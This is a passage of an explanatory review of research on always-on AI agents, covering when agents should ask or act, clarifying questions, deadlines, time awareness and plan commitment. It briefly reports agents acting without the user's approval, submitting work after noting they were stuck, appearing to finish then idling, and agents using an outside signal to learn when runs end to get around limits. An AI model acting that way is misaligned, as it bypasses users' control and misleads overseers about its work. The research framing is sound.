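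These averages cover both agents that act without permission and agents that ask for permission after the user has told them to go ahead. Another part of the study suggests that people mind acting without permission more. Participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's instruction about approval and one that followed the instruction but left out a detail. When the user wanted to approve each action, 68% chose the incomplete work, compared with 15% when the user had told the agent to act alone. An accounts agent that sends a correct credit note without approval may therefore lose more goodwill than one that asks an unnecessary question. However, repeated questions also made at least one participant stop trusting the agent.

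Participants were far more forgiving about quality when the agent worked in off hours. Only 27% would accept correct help that competed with their current task, while 98% would use work done overnight, even if it needed about 20 minutes of correction the next day. The scenarios explain part of this gap. In one, immediate help used up the AI allowance the user needed to finish a job application due that evening, so refusing it was sensible however good the help was. In a fairer comparison, which removed these conflicts and left only a ten-minute review, 64% still preferred to have the work done overnight. One of the other participants wanted to be present to correct the agent if it made a mistake.

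In the researchers' simulated tests, where language models judged trust, permission seemed to matter much less. Two models rated how much a user would trust each agent. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it had gone exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52% of cases. Across all runs, their ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (*r* = 0.70) and weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's preference (*r* = 0.23).

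The comparison with people is indirect, because the judges and the participants rated different interactions. The simulated agents also often did too little. In 77% of the tasks that users had fully delegated, they made no valid attempt at the action. People may forgive that more easily too. A simple way to find out would be to have the judges rate the same four week-long records. Until someone does, a developer who tests a new agent only with such judges could release one that does excellent work but steadily loses its users' trust.

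The size of the drop in trust is also uncertain because participants only imagined the agent's help. In the language-class story, the user repeats the instruction the day before the agent breaks it, which makes the breach hard to overlook. In practice, a busy person might not notice, or might be glad to find the session already in the calendar.

### A trial with initiative switched on or off

Early users of the always-on agents released in 2026 have offered only anecdotes, such as Ortiz's praise for her dot and the story of the forgotten invoice. These can't show how the same person would have done with an equally capable agent that waited for requests.

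A long randomized trial could test whether people gain from help they did not ask for. Every participant would get the same agent, with the same model, memory, permissions and access to files, and could request anything. For half of them, the agent would also start work and make suggestions unasked. This would avoid the weakness in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where only the proactive assistant could see the code. A third group could receive unrequested work only as a morning summary, to test whether the preference for off-hours help holds in real use.

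The trial should run for several months, so that the novelty wears off and a few mistakes have time to affect trust. Switching each person between versions every week would be cheaper, but distrust from a bad week would carry over into the next. At the wholesale firm, colleagues share the agent's results, so assigning whole teams to one version would be better.

Researchers would need to record all the time people spend on the agent's work, including time spent on suggestions they discard. They would also need to record results, such as unpaid invoices recovered and complaints answered. People who turn the feature off should stay in the analysis, because otherwise the results would describe only those who liked it. At the end, everyone could choose which version to keep.

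Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose proactive help saves ten minutes a day, and the time different people take to do the same work has a standard deviation of 40 minutes. By a common rule of thumb, each group then needs about 16 × (40/10)², or 256 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Measuring everyone's working time for a month beforehand would reduce that number, but assigning whole teams rather than individuals would increase it.

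## Can agents tell when to ask and when to act?

A question interrupts a person just as an unwanted suggestion does, and it can also delay the work until someone replies. An agent that guesses instead of asking avoids the delay but may do the wrong task.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the manager at the wholesale firm writes to the accounts agent, "Cancel the deliveries to the closed shops." The agent sees a 70% chance that this means every shop that is shut at the moment. There is a 30% chance that the manager wants to keep the deliveries to shops that are only closed for renovation, which will need stock to reopen. A right guess is worth 10 points and a wrong one −10, so acting on the likelier reading is worth

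0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If the agent asks first and gets a clear answer, it is certain to earn 10 points, minus a penalty for burdening the manager with the question. The answer adds 6 points, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 6. An agent that was 95% sure would get 9 points by guessing, so asking would be better only if the penalty were less than 1. Horvitz's thresholds use the same comparison, but his agent could also do nothing, because nobody had requested anything.

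Decision theorists have called this quantity the value of information since the 1960s. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned it into a procedure for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is and drafts a few closed questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its choice. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

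A simpler method is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, but this ignores the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess in an animal guessing game earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If the model is 90% confident, a reply that removes all doubt raises its expected score by 0.1 points in the game and 1 point in the diagnosis. If asking deducts half a point, it is worthwhile only for the diagnosis. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It still relies on the model's own probabilities, so an agent that is wrongly 99% sure will rarely ask.

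Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no value as information if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its actions. Even an informative answer can have no value if the agent would act the same way regardless. Suppose the manager's reply is equally likely to leave the agent 85% or 55% sure of the more likely reading. The agent would cancel the same deliveries in both cases, and the average value would still be 4.

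### When the person is asleep

Now suppose the agent reads the message at ten in the evening and the manager can't answer until seven in the morning. The warehouse packs orders overnight, and each hour of waiting loses 0.75 points on average. If asking takes away 1 point, asking and waiting is worth 10 − 1 − 6.75 = 2.25 points, which is less than guessing is worth.

Both readings include the shops that have closed for good, so the agent's third option is to cancel their deliveries at once and ask only about the shops under renovation. If that reduces the loss to 0.25 points an hour, this option is worth 10 − 1 − 2.25 = 6.75 points.

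| Option overnight | Agent 70% sure | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 4 | 9 |
| Ask and wait | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Do the shared part, ask about the rest | 6.75 | 6.75 |

A question also loses value if the agent works for a long time before asking it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 task variants that each lacked some information. The agents could not ask. Instead, a message supplied the missing detail after 10% to 90% of the actions the task normally takes. On a set of short tasks with software tools, the share that agents solved at least once in three attempts was:

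| When the detail arrived | Goal unclear | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know what it should produce therefore has to ask almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about data sources stay useful until about halfway through the work, but agents that learned them at 30% did only three points better than agents that never did, and some of the groups were small. Late information can still help. In software tasks that lacked a rule or limit, agents succeeded 56% of the time without the missing detail and 68% of the time when it arrived after 90% of the work.

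In another 300 sessions, the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through, which is too late to clear up an unclear goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That seems harsh because every session lacked some information, although an agent could sometimes succeed without it.

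### Requests with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice that a request is incomplete. The researchers had a model shorten 500 real reports of software problems, dropping details such as error messages. A simulated user had the full report and used it to answer questions.

When the instructions required models to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. These figures include problems the models could solve without asking, so they overstate how much asking helped. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

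In a second experiment, models received either the full or the shortened report and chose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking.

| Model and instruction | Asked although the report was complete | Didn't ask although details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, may ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asking is critical | 3% | 18% |
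| Claude Sonnet 3.5, may ask | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, must check for gaps | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, must check for gaps | 95% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any instruction | 0% | 100% |

For most of these models, encouragement to ask reduced missed gaps but increased needless questions. Which error is worse depends on whether anyone is there to reply. On 100 requests, 20 of which lack a detail, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would miss about 16 gaps and ask no needless questions if it were allowed to ask. If it were required to check, it would miss about 2 and ask 19 needless questions. If a wrong guess loses 10 points and a needless question loses 1, allowing questions loses about 160 points and requiring checks loses about 40. But if each needless question leaves a job undone overnight and also loses 10 points, requiring checks loses about 210 points and becomes the worse choice.

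*Ambig-SWE* tested models that are now old, on tasks whose missing information was noticeable from the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each, most of which appear only once the agent is working. For example, one database request refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%.

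The grading accounts for part of this collapse, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a typical task in only about 14% of single attempts. Claude also didn't always ask about the gaps it noticed. In 45% of the cases where it failed to follow the task's requirements, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

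An agent can't avoid this problem by asking everything at the beginning. When Claude saw the task description but not the database, it found 11% of the gaps. An accounts agent will likewise discover many of its questions partway through the night.

### Preferences that users don't mention

Some details missing from a user's request are in the agent's own records. *π-Bench* (2026) has 100 tasks for five invented users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user works through 20 sessions with the same agent. The first request in a session leaves out preferences and requirements, such as a file format the user chose weeks earlier, and some tasks depend on the results of previous ones.

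The proactivity score is the share of hidden requirements that the agent either satisfies unprompted or asks a targeted question about. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually states the requirement. A separate score measures the quality of the finished work. GPT-5.4 scored 67% on proactivity and 66% on the work. Kimi K2.5 scored 43% and 62%, so its work was fairly good, but the user had to state most of the hidden requirements. When the researchers removed the related earlier sessions, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and work quality by 2.5.

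A question about one small preference is often not worth asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with several yes-or-no preferences and, in its basic version, deducts one point for each question and one for each wrong guess. Even a random guess is right half the time, so guessing loses at most half a point on average, while asking loses a full point. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also improves the agent's guesses about other preferences.

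Asking can also be worthwhile if the agent reuses the answer. At 95% confidence, knowing what the manager means by "closed shops" was worth 1 point. If the manager gives the same instruction every month, the agent has to ask only once, and the answer is worth 12 points over a year.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for this reason. Its 20 simulated users have 284 standing preferences that they never volunteer, such as avoiding loud or crowded events. The agent first handles everyday tasks while the user is available. Later, while the user is offline, the agent must make decisions that each depend on one of the preferences, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

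In a test by Wu and colleagues, eight models made the right decision in 15% to 24% of cases by default, and in 83% to 97% when given the relevant preference. The default scores are low partly because the researchers kept only decisions that an agent without the preference usually got wrong. Telling the models to ask about lasting preferences, or to ask one such question per session, raised the scores by at most 12 points.

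The models' main difficulty was choosing what to ask about. When they had to ask once per session, seven of the eight did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about one of the hidden preferences. This measure is strict, because a question about some other real preference counted as a miss. The researchers also wrote the earlier tasks without reference to the preferences, so everyday work might give a real assistant better clues.

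### Training a model to ask

Since instructions alone have limited effect, several groups have trained models to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk, which rewards both the decision to ask and the quality of the question. One training example asks for the amount of a tax loss carried forward, but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Training proceeds as follows:

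1. The model makes five attempts at the same problem. In each, it can ask up to three questions before answering, and a second model that knows the intended meaning plays the user.
2. The software compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a score between 0 and 1 for the words they share.
3. It adds 0.3 if the request was ambiguous and the model asked. It subtracts 0.3 if the model failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Staying silent on a clear request earns nothing extra.
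4. For each question, a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the difference in the logarithms of the two probabilities, within set limits. A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 60% earns 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33, and one that changes nothing earns 0.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely.

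The copy in step 4 stays frozen so that the value of a reply doesn't shift as the model learns. On questions about financial tables, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 after ordinary training on example dialogues, and it never asked for clarification. After training with these rewards, it scored 0.80 and asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Most of its questions would be needless, because only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones.

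Rewards of this kind also determine when interrupting someone is worthwhile. With the values in step 3, asking has a higher expected reward than not asking if the chance that the request is ambiguous is above one in three, before counting any effect on the answer. Trinh and colleagues gave their model 0.3 for a question that addressed a gap and took away 0.1 for one that didn't, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of addressing a gap is above 25%. Their training improved both the questions and the results, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming. But neither set of rewards changes when the person is asleep or has already answered five questions.

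The person must also be able to answer the question. Users can usually copy an error message, but few can describe a program's internal state. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded questions that were new, specific to the problem, answerable by the user and important for the task. Their small model raised a programming agent's success rate from 22% to 37% with an average of 3.0 questions. GPT-5's questions led to almost the same success rate, but it asked an average of 5.1. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24%, hardly better than asking nothing.

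### Questions and interruptions in practice

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

Claude's reasons for stopping suggest that many of these questions had little to do with unclear requests. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and clarified a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. It also stopped to get test results, credentials or approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in some of those cases the agent perhaps should have asked. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

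New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. The interruption rate therefore partly measures how people supervise the agent. It also doesn't count wrong guesses that people discover later. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, could help because it records when users correct the agent, reject its work or report that the result is broken.

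These sessions differ from an open-ended mandate because the person is usually nearby and has chosen the work. In about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). An accounts agent working overnight has to decide more of what to do for itself, and it waits longer for answers to its questions.

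### Tests that reward guessing and tests that reward asking

Most benchmarks give an agent complete instructions and nobody to ask. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right and a question always scores zero, the agent should guess every time. Developers who train or choose models by such scores will tend to get models that guess. AutoBuddy-Bench has the same bias, since GPT-6.1 Sol could lose credit by stopping to ask but could not gain any.

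A benchmark encourages models to ask too many questions if every request lacks something and asking carries no penalty. *π-Bench* has some of this bias. It gives an agent as much proactivity credit for asking about a file format as for finding the format in last month's files, although only the question takes up the user's time.

Trinh and colleagues penalize both asking too little and asking too much. Their score combines the share of gaps that the agent resolves with the share of its questions that address a gap. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. But every task in their benchmark has gaps, so it doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a complete request. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this by pairing tasks in which the agent should ask with versions in which it should act. It also cites earlier work in which ten models asked too little, and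 the problem got worse as conversations got longer.

A better test for always-on agents would use such pairs and state when the person can reply. In one version of the delivery request, some shops are closed for renovation. In the other, every closed shop has closed for good, so the agent has nothing to ask. The manager could reply at once, in an hour or the next morning. The score would be the value of the final result minus a penalty for each question and for any delay. Evaluators could check whether an agent asks more when a mistake would do more harm and less when the answer will take longer. They could also check whether, while it waits, the agent cancels the deliveries that both readings cover.

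## Can agents keep track of time, deadlines and dependencies?

An agent that sends its manager a question and pauses until the next message cannot sense how long it was paused. Its language model receives the same sequence of tokens whether that message arrives after ten seconds or ten hours. The model can tell the difference only if the harness writes a timestamp into the text or the model calls a tool that reads a clock.

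*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists the information a model has about time. It has learned from its training data roughly how long tasks take people, and the harness can supply the current time. But it has no information about how fast it is running or how long it has been writing a reply. Two hundred tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer, and the model's input would be the same in all three cases.

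### A report that needs data

Suppose it is noon and the accounts agent has two jobs. Task B takes two hours and is due at 15:00. Report A takes one hour and is due at 17:00, but it needs data from the bank, which arrive three hours after the agent requests them.

| Time | Agent does B before requesting the data | Agent requests the data first |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Starts B | Requests the data, starts B |
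| 14:00 | Finishes B, requests the data | Finishes B |
| 15:00 | Waits | Data arrive, starts A |
| 16:00 | Waits | Finishes A |
| 17:00 | Data arrive, starts A | |
| 18:00 | Finishes A, an hour late | |

A dependency exists when one step can't start until another has finished. Here, the report depends on the data, and the data depend on the request. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it determines the earliest time everything can be finished. The request, the three-hour wait and the hour of writing take four hours, so the agent can't finish both jobs before 16:00, however quickly it does B.

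Slack is how long a step can wait without making anything miss its deadline. To meet the 17:00 deadline, the agent must start writing by 16:00, so it must request the data by 13:00. At noon, the request has one hour of slack, as does B, which must also start by 13:00.

Doing the task with the earliest due date first fails here because it puts B ahead of every step of the report. The rule works if each step gets its own deadline, which makes the request due at 13:00, before B. Ordinary software can calculate these deadlines for hundreds of tasks, but someone has to tell it which steps depend on which and how long each one takes. *PeakBench* (2026) therefore tests separately whether an agent gets the prerequisites between steps right and whether it schedules the steps well once it has the correct prerequisites.

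The example also shows how accurate the agent's estimates have to be. If the agent sends the request at noon, it could take two hours instead of one to write the report and still finish on time. But if the data took five hours to arrive, the report would be late whatever order the agent did the tasks in, and the agent should tell the manager so at noon instead of at five.

### Noticing that information is out of date

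An agent that checked at nine whether a customer had paid should check again if the manager asks at three, but it can reuse the company registration number it looked up earlier. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this distinction, using 1,864 conversations built from 76 scenarios that ranged from archives that hardly change to stock prices. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from earlier results or by calling a tool again. Each had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged which of the two responses was better, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed.

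The score averages a model's accuracy on cases where people wanted a new look-up and on cases where they didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, which suggests that the models became more cautious in general more than that they judged how old the earlier result was. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have used the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed.

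A general reminder to consider elapsed time made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. When Cheng and colleagues trained small open models on people's judgments, the models improved greatly. This suggests that the weakness comes from what developers train models to do, and that developers can correct it.

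Newer models usually check the clock but don't always use what they learn. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6, with notes on how to prepare. The user came back one or four months after the appointment date and asked how to plan the evening. Nothing in the record showed whether the user had gone.

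Of the 92 answers in which a model had checked the clock, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. In a larger set of 346 answers with visible reasoning, 342 noted there that the date had passed, but 116 of those still helped the user prepare for the appointment. Results varied widely between models. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made this mistake, while the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 cases. The saved notes may have encouraged the error, since they included a plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day.

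Stating outright that the date had passed reduced such answers from 73 to 0 in 123 matched cases. Putting only the current date in the request reduced them from 71 to 28 in 118. A harness should therefore compare the dates itself and give the model the result. But that result doesn't show what happened at the appointment. About half of the corrected answers contained wording associated with a completed event, although that count includes hedged phrases. An accounts agent could similarly stop warning about a payment due last Friday and start treating it as paid.

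### Negotiating against a deadline

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models change their behavior as a deadline approaches. Two copies of a model, playing a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiated salary, vacation and other terms. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule but had no clock.

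GPT-5.1's chat version reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when it was told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also included the number of seconds left. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, it reached a deal in 98% to 100%. The average message had 93 words and used about 37 seconds, so the time limits allowed roughly six to ten messages, about as many as the turn limits. The agents could have worked this out from the rule for how much time a message used. Their offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but without it they seldom accepted one in time.

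A missing clock doesn't fully explain the failure. A repeated note that the deadline was approaching, with no number in it, led to more deals than the countdown did. Sehgal and colleagues also told models to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each move, with very different results:

| Model | Told the limit once | Told to track time itself | Told the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
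| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

An agent in an ordinary harness can look up the time, so it would rarely be as badly informed as the agents that were told the time limit only once. The finding that the same reminder can help one model and hinder another is more useful to developers. No people negotiated under the same limits, so it is unclear how much worse the models did than a human negotiator would have.

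### Estimating and controlling how long work takes

To plan the afternoon in the example, the agent needs to know that B takes two hours. Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's almost four times. Both gave durations that would suit a person doing the task. The other two, both small open models, had median estimates that were too low, and their estimates were not significantly related to the actual times.

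Garikaparthi also had models pick the slower of two tasks. When the task that seemed harder was actually faster, GPT-5 was right in only 2 of 11 pairs. This is a limited problem for scheduling, because some of those pairs differed by well under a second, and a scheduler mostly needs to recognize larger differences, such as a report taking longer than an email. Models were almost always right about pairs chosen at random.

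*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested much newer models on longer work, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks that covered programming, office software and research, among other areas. All three models forecast a median run time of 15 minutes, but the median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high.

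If the accounts agent overestimated B by a factor of three, it would expect to need six hours and might tell the manager at noon that it couldn't meet the 15:00 deadline. A harness could record how long past jobs took and correct new estimates for any consistent bias. That would help with Sol, whose forecasts were about three times too high on average. It would help less with Fable and Astra, whose average biases were only factors of 1.3 and 1.4, because most of their error varied from task to task.

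Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work for set times ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task at three requested durations, with the longest usually 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Ended within 5% of the requested time | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |
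| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the request. When the researchers swapped Fable's and Astra's harnesses, most of the difference between the two persisted, so it came mainly from the models.

Whether Fable's behavior is a fault depends on the job. The longest runs scored higher than the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks, so stopping early often didn't lower the score. But in one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. An agent that runs for the full time requested may also not spend all of it on new work. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept. A manager who asks an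 agent for a night's work on the accounts should therefore check what it did as well as when it stopped.

Agents are much better at reporting how long a finished run took, as long as the session still contains timestamps and other clues. Sol's answers were then typically within 7% of the actual duration. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short quiz questions. A log of start and end times solves this problem without changing the model.

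Controlling how long it runs could also help an agent get around its limits. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation into agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

### Remembering to act later

After requesting the data, the agent has to remember to start the report when the data arrive. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to do something intended when a later condition is met. The condition can be a time, such as 15:00, or an event, such as the bank's reply. An agent can fail to start the report even if it recalls every detail of it.

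*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people play through an imaginary week. At each of 80 steps, the agent picks an everyday activity and decides which of its postponed tasks are due, from a list that includes false ones. Some of the conditions that make a task due are visible in the story, but for others the agent must check a clock, an inbox or another source. Messages also cancel or reschedule tasks. The score combines the share of due tasks the agent does and the share of its actions that were due.

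Eight models averaged 60.0% without extra help. Keeping a to-do list raised this to 62.8%, and letting the agent choose whether to receive regular reminders to check its sources raised it to 65.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with these optional reminders. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes lowered the average to 57.8%. They helped agents catch more of the tasks that required checking something, but the number of actions that weren't due rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models. An accounts agent woken every half hour could likewise notice more but also act too early. No setup got more than half of the rescheduled or changed tasks right, or more than half of the tasks that carried over to a later day.

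Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, present a method called Pro-Memory. In their example, a user asks the agent to share some slides once they are approved. Most memory systems retrieve whatever resembles the current situation, so a discussion about revising the slides could lead the agent to share them too soon. Pro-Memory separates remembering the task from deciding that it is due:

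1. **Formation.** The model records the goal, any condition for acting, whether the task is one-time or recurring, and which messages it came from. It doesn't choose the exact action yet.
2. **Maintenance.** The task stays on the list until it is done or withdrawn. If someone reschedules it, the system links the new message to the task and keeps the original.
3. **Initiation.** When something happens, the model compares it with the messages linked to the task. It then acts, looks up a missing fact or waits. It can also conclude that someone has already done the task or withdrawn it.
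4. **Enactment.** The system combines the resulting action with whatever else the agent wants to do and checks it. Once the agent has carried out a one-time action, the task comes off the list.

On Liu and Gabriel's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% without a memory system, 65% with the best existing one and 73% with Pro-Memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%, 73% and 76% in the same three conditions. In one case, the agent had to phone an insurance desk at a set time, and someone later canceled the call. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the call after it was canceled.

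Pro-Memory's advantage over the best existing system may be smaller than the Claude results suggest, because with those models it also learned from the grader's feedback after each simulated day, which an agent at a firm wouldn't normally get. With GPT-4o, it scored 70% on this test without feedback, against 69% for the best existing system and 48% for no memory system. The Claude models lost only about two points when Bei and colleagues discarded pending tasks at each new event, but Haiku lost more than eight when they replaced the messages linked to each task with the most recent ones. So for Haiku, having the right evidence for deciding when to act mattered more than keeping the list of pending tasks.

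### What ordinary software already solves

Some of these failures need no better model, because a harness can do the work with ordinary code.

| Component | What it solves | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The current time and the length of past runs | Judging whether old information still holds |
| Calendar | Storing deadlines and showing which have passed | Noticing a deadline in a message, and finding out what happened |
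| Scheduler | Starting a run at a set time and ordering steps | Supplying durations and dependencies, and checking that the action worked |

A timer that starts the agent at 15:00 can't ensure that the data have arrived. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulated smart home, where agents had to bring about certain conditions by certain times. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so in 8 each. The agents often scheduled an action, but the device wasn't in the right state when it needed to be, or the room didn't reach the target conditions by the deadline.

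Agents also have to revise a plan when results arrive late or in the wrong order. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 200 tasks in which a main agent kept working while helper agents did parts of the job. In one task, an older offer arrived after the agent had agreed on a price of $42, and the agent had to ignore it. In others, the agent had to redo earlier work because of a late result. The researchers scored the final outcome and whether the agent changed what it needed to, left valid work alone, avoided forbidden changes and repeated the necessary checks.

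The agents scored between 19 and 45 out of 100. They did worst when a helper sent the same report twice or failed to do its part. They completed 26.0% of the tasks when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when all the results arrived together. Telling three of the agents to make a new plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Besides replanning often, an agent must therefore recognize which parts of the plan a result affects. At the wholesale firm, a corrected bank file might change one total in the report and leave the rest of the work valid.

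### A test with a late delivery

A better test for always-on agents would simulate a working day with several jobs, waiting times and deadlines, so that code could calculate the best schedule. Every agent would have a clock, a calendar and a scheduler. One version would state the dependencies and durations in the instructions, and another would require the agent to find or estimate them. If an agent did well only when given this information, it would need to improve its estimates or its reading of the records rather than its scheduler.

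The test should also disrupt the agent's plan during the day. In the noon example, the bank might write at 14:00 that the data will come at 16:30. The report can't be ready before 17:30, so the agent should warn the manager at once and prepare whatever doesn't need the data. In a matching case, the data would come at 15:30, so the agent could still finish by 16:30 and should carry on without bothering anyone. Evaluators could compare the agent's finishing times with the best possible ones, give credit for early warnings about unavoidable delays, and deduct points for needless warnings.

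## Do agents keep to their goal when new information arrives?

If the bank writes that its data will be late, the accounts agent should change its plan for the afternoon but not its goal. Most other messages should change neither. The agent would finish nothing if it rethought its work at every message, but if it never did so, it might finish something nobody needs any more.

### How often to reconsider

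In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described intention as a form of commitment. Someone who intends to finish a report today has settled on doing so and reconsiders only for a good reason. The intention also rules out options that conflict with it, such as a long lunch. People need this stability because they have little time to deliberate and because other plans depend on what they have already decided.

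Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how committed an agent should be to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by reaching them in time. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. But when the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they dropped hopeless plans and noticed new holes.

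The same trade-off applies at the wholesale firm. Suppose a job takes an hour, and there is a chance *p* that something makes it pointless in the meantime, such as a customer paying the invoice that the agent is chasing. A bold agent completes 1 − *p* useful jobs an hour. A cautious agent stops six times per job to reread its messages, for five minutes each time, so a job takes 90 minutes. If the job becomes pointless, it stops after 45 minutes on average. It completes

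60 × (1 − *p*) / (90 − 45*p*)

useful jobs an hour, which beats the bold agent only when *p* is above 2/3. If each check took one minute, caution would pay whenever *p* was above 2/11, or about 18%. The agent could also check only messages that concern the job in hand, which comes closer to the ideal of reconsidering exactly when it would change the plan.

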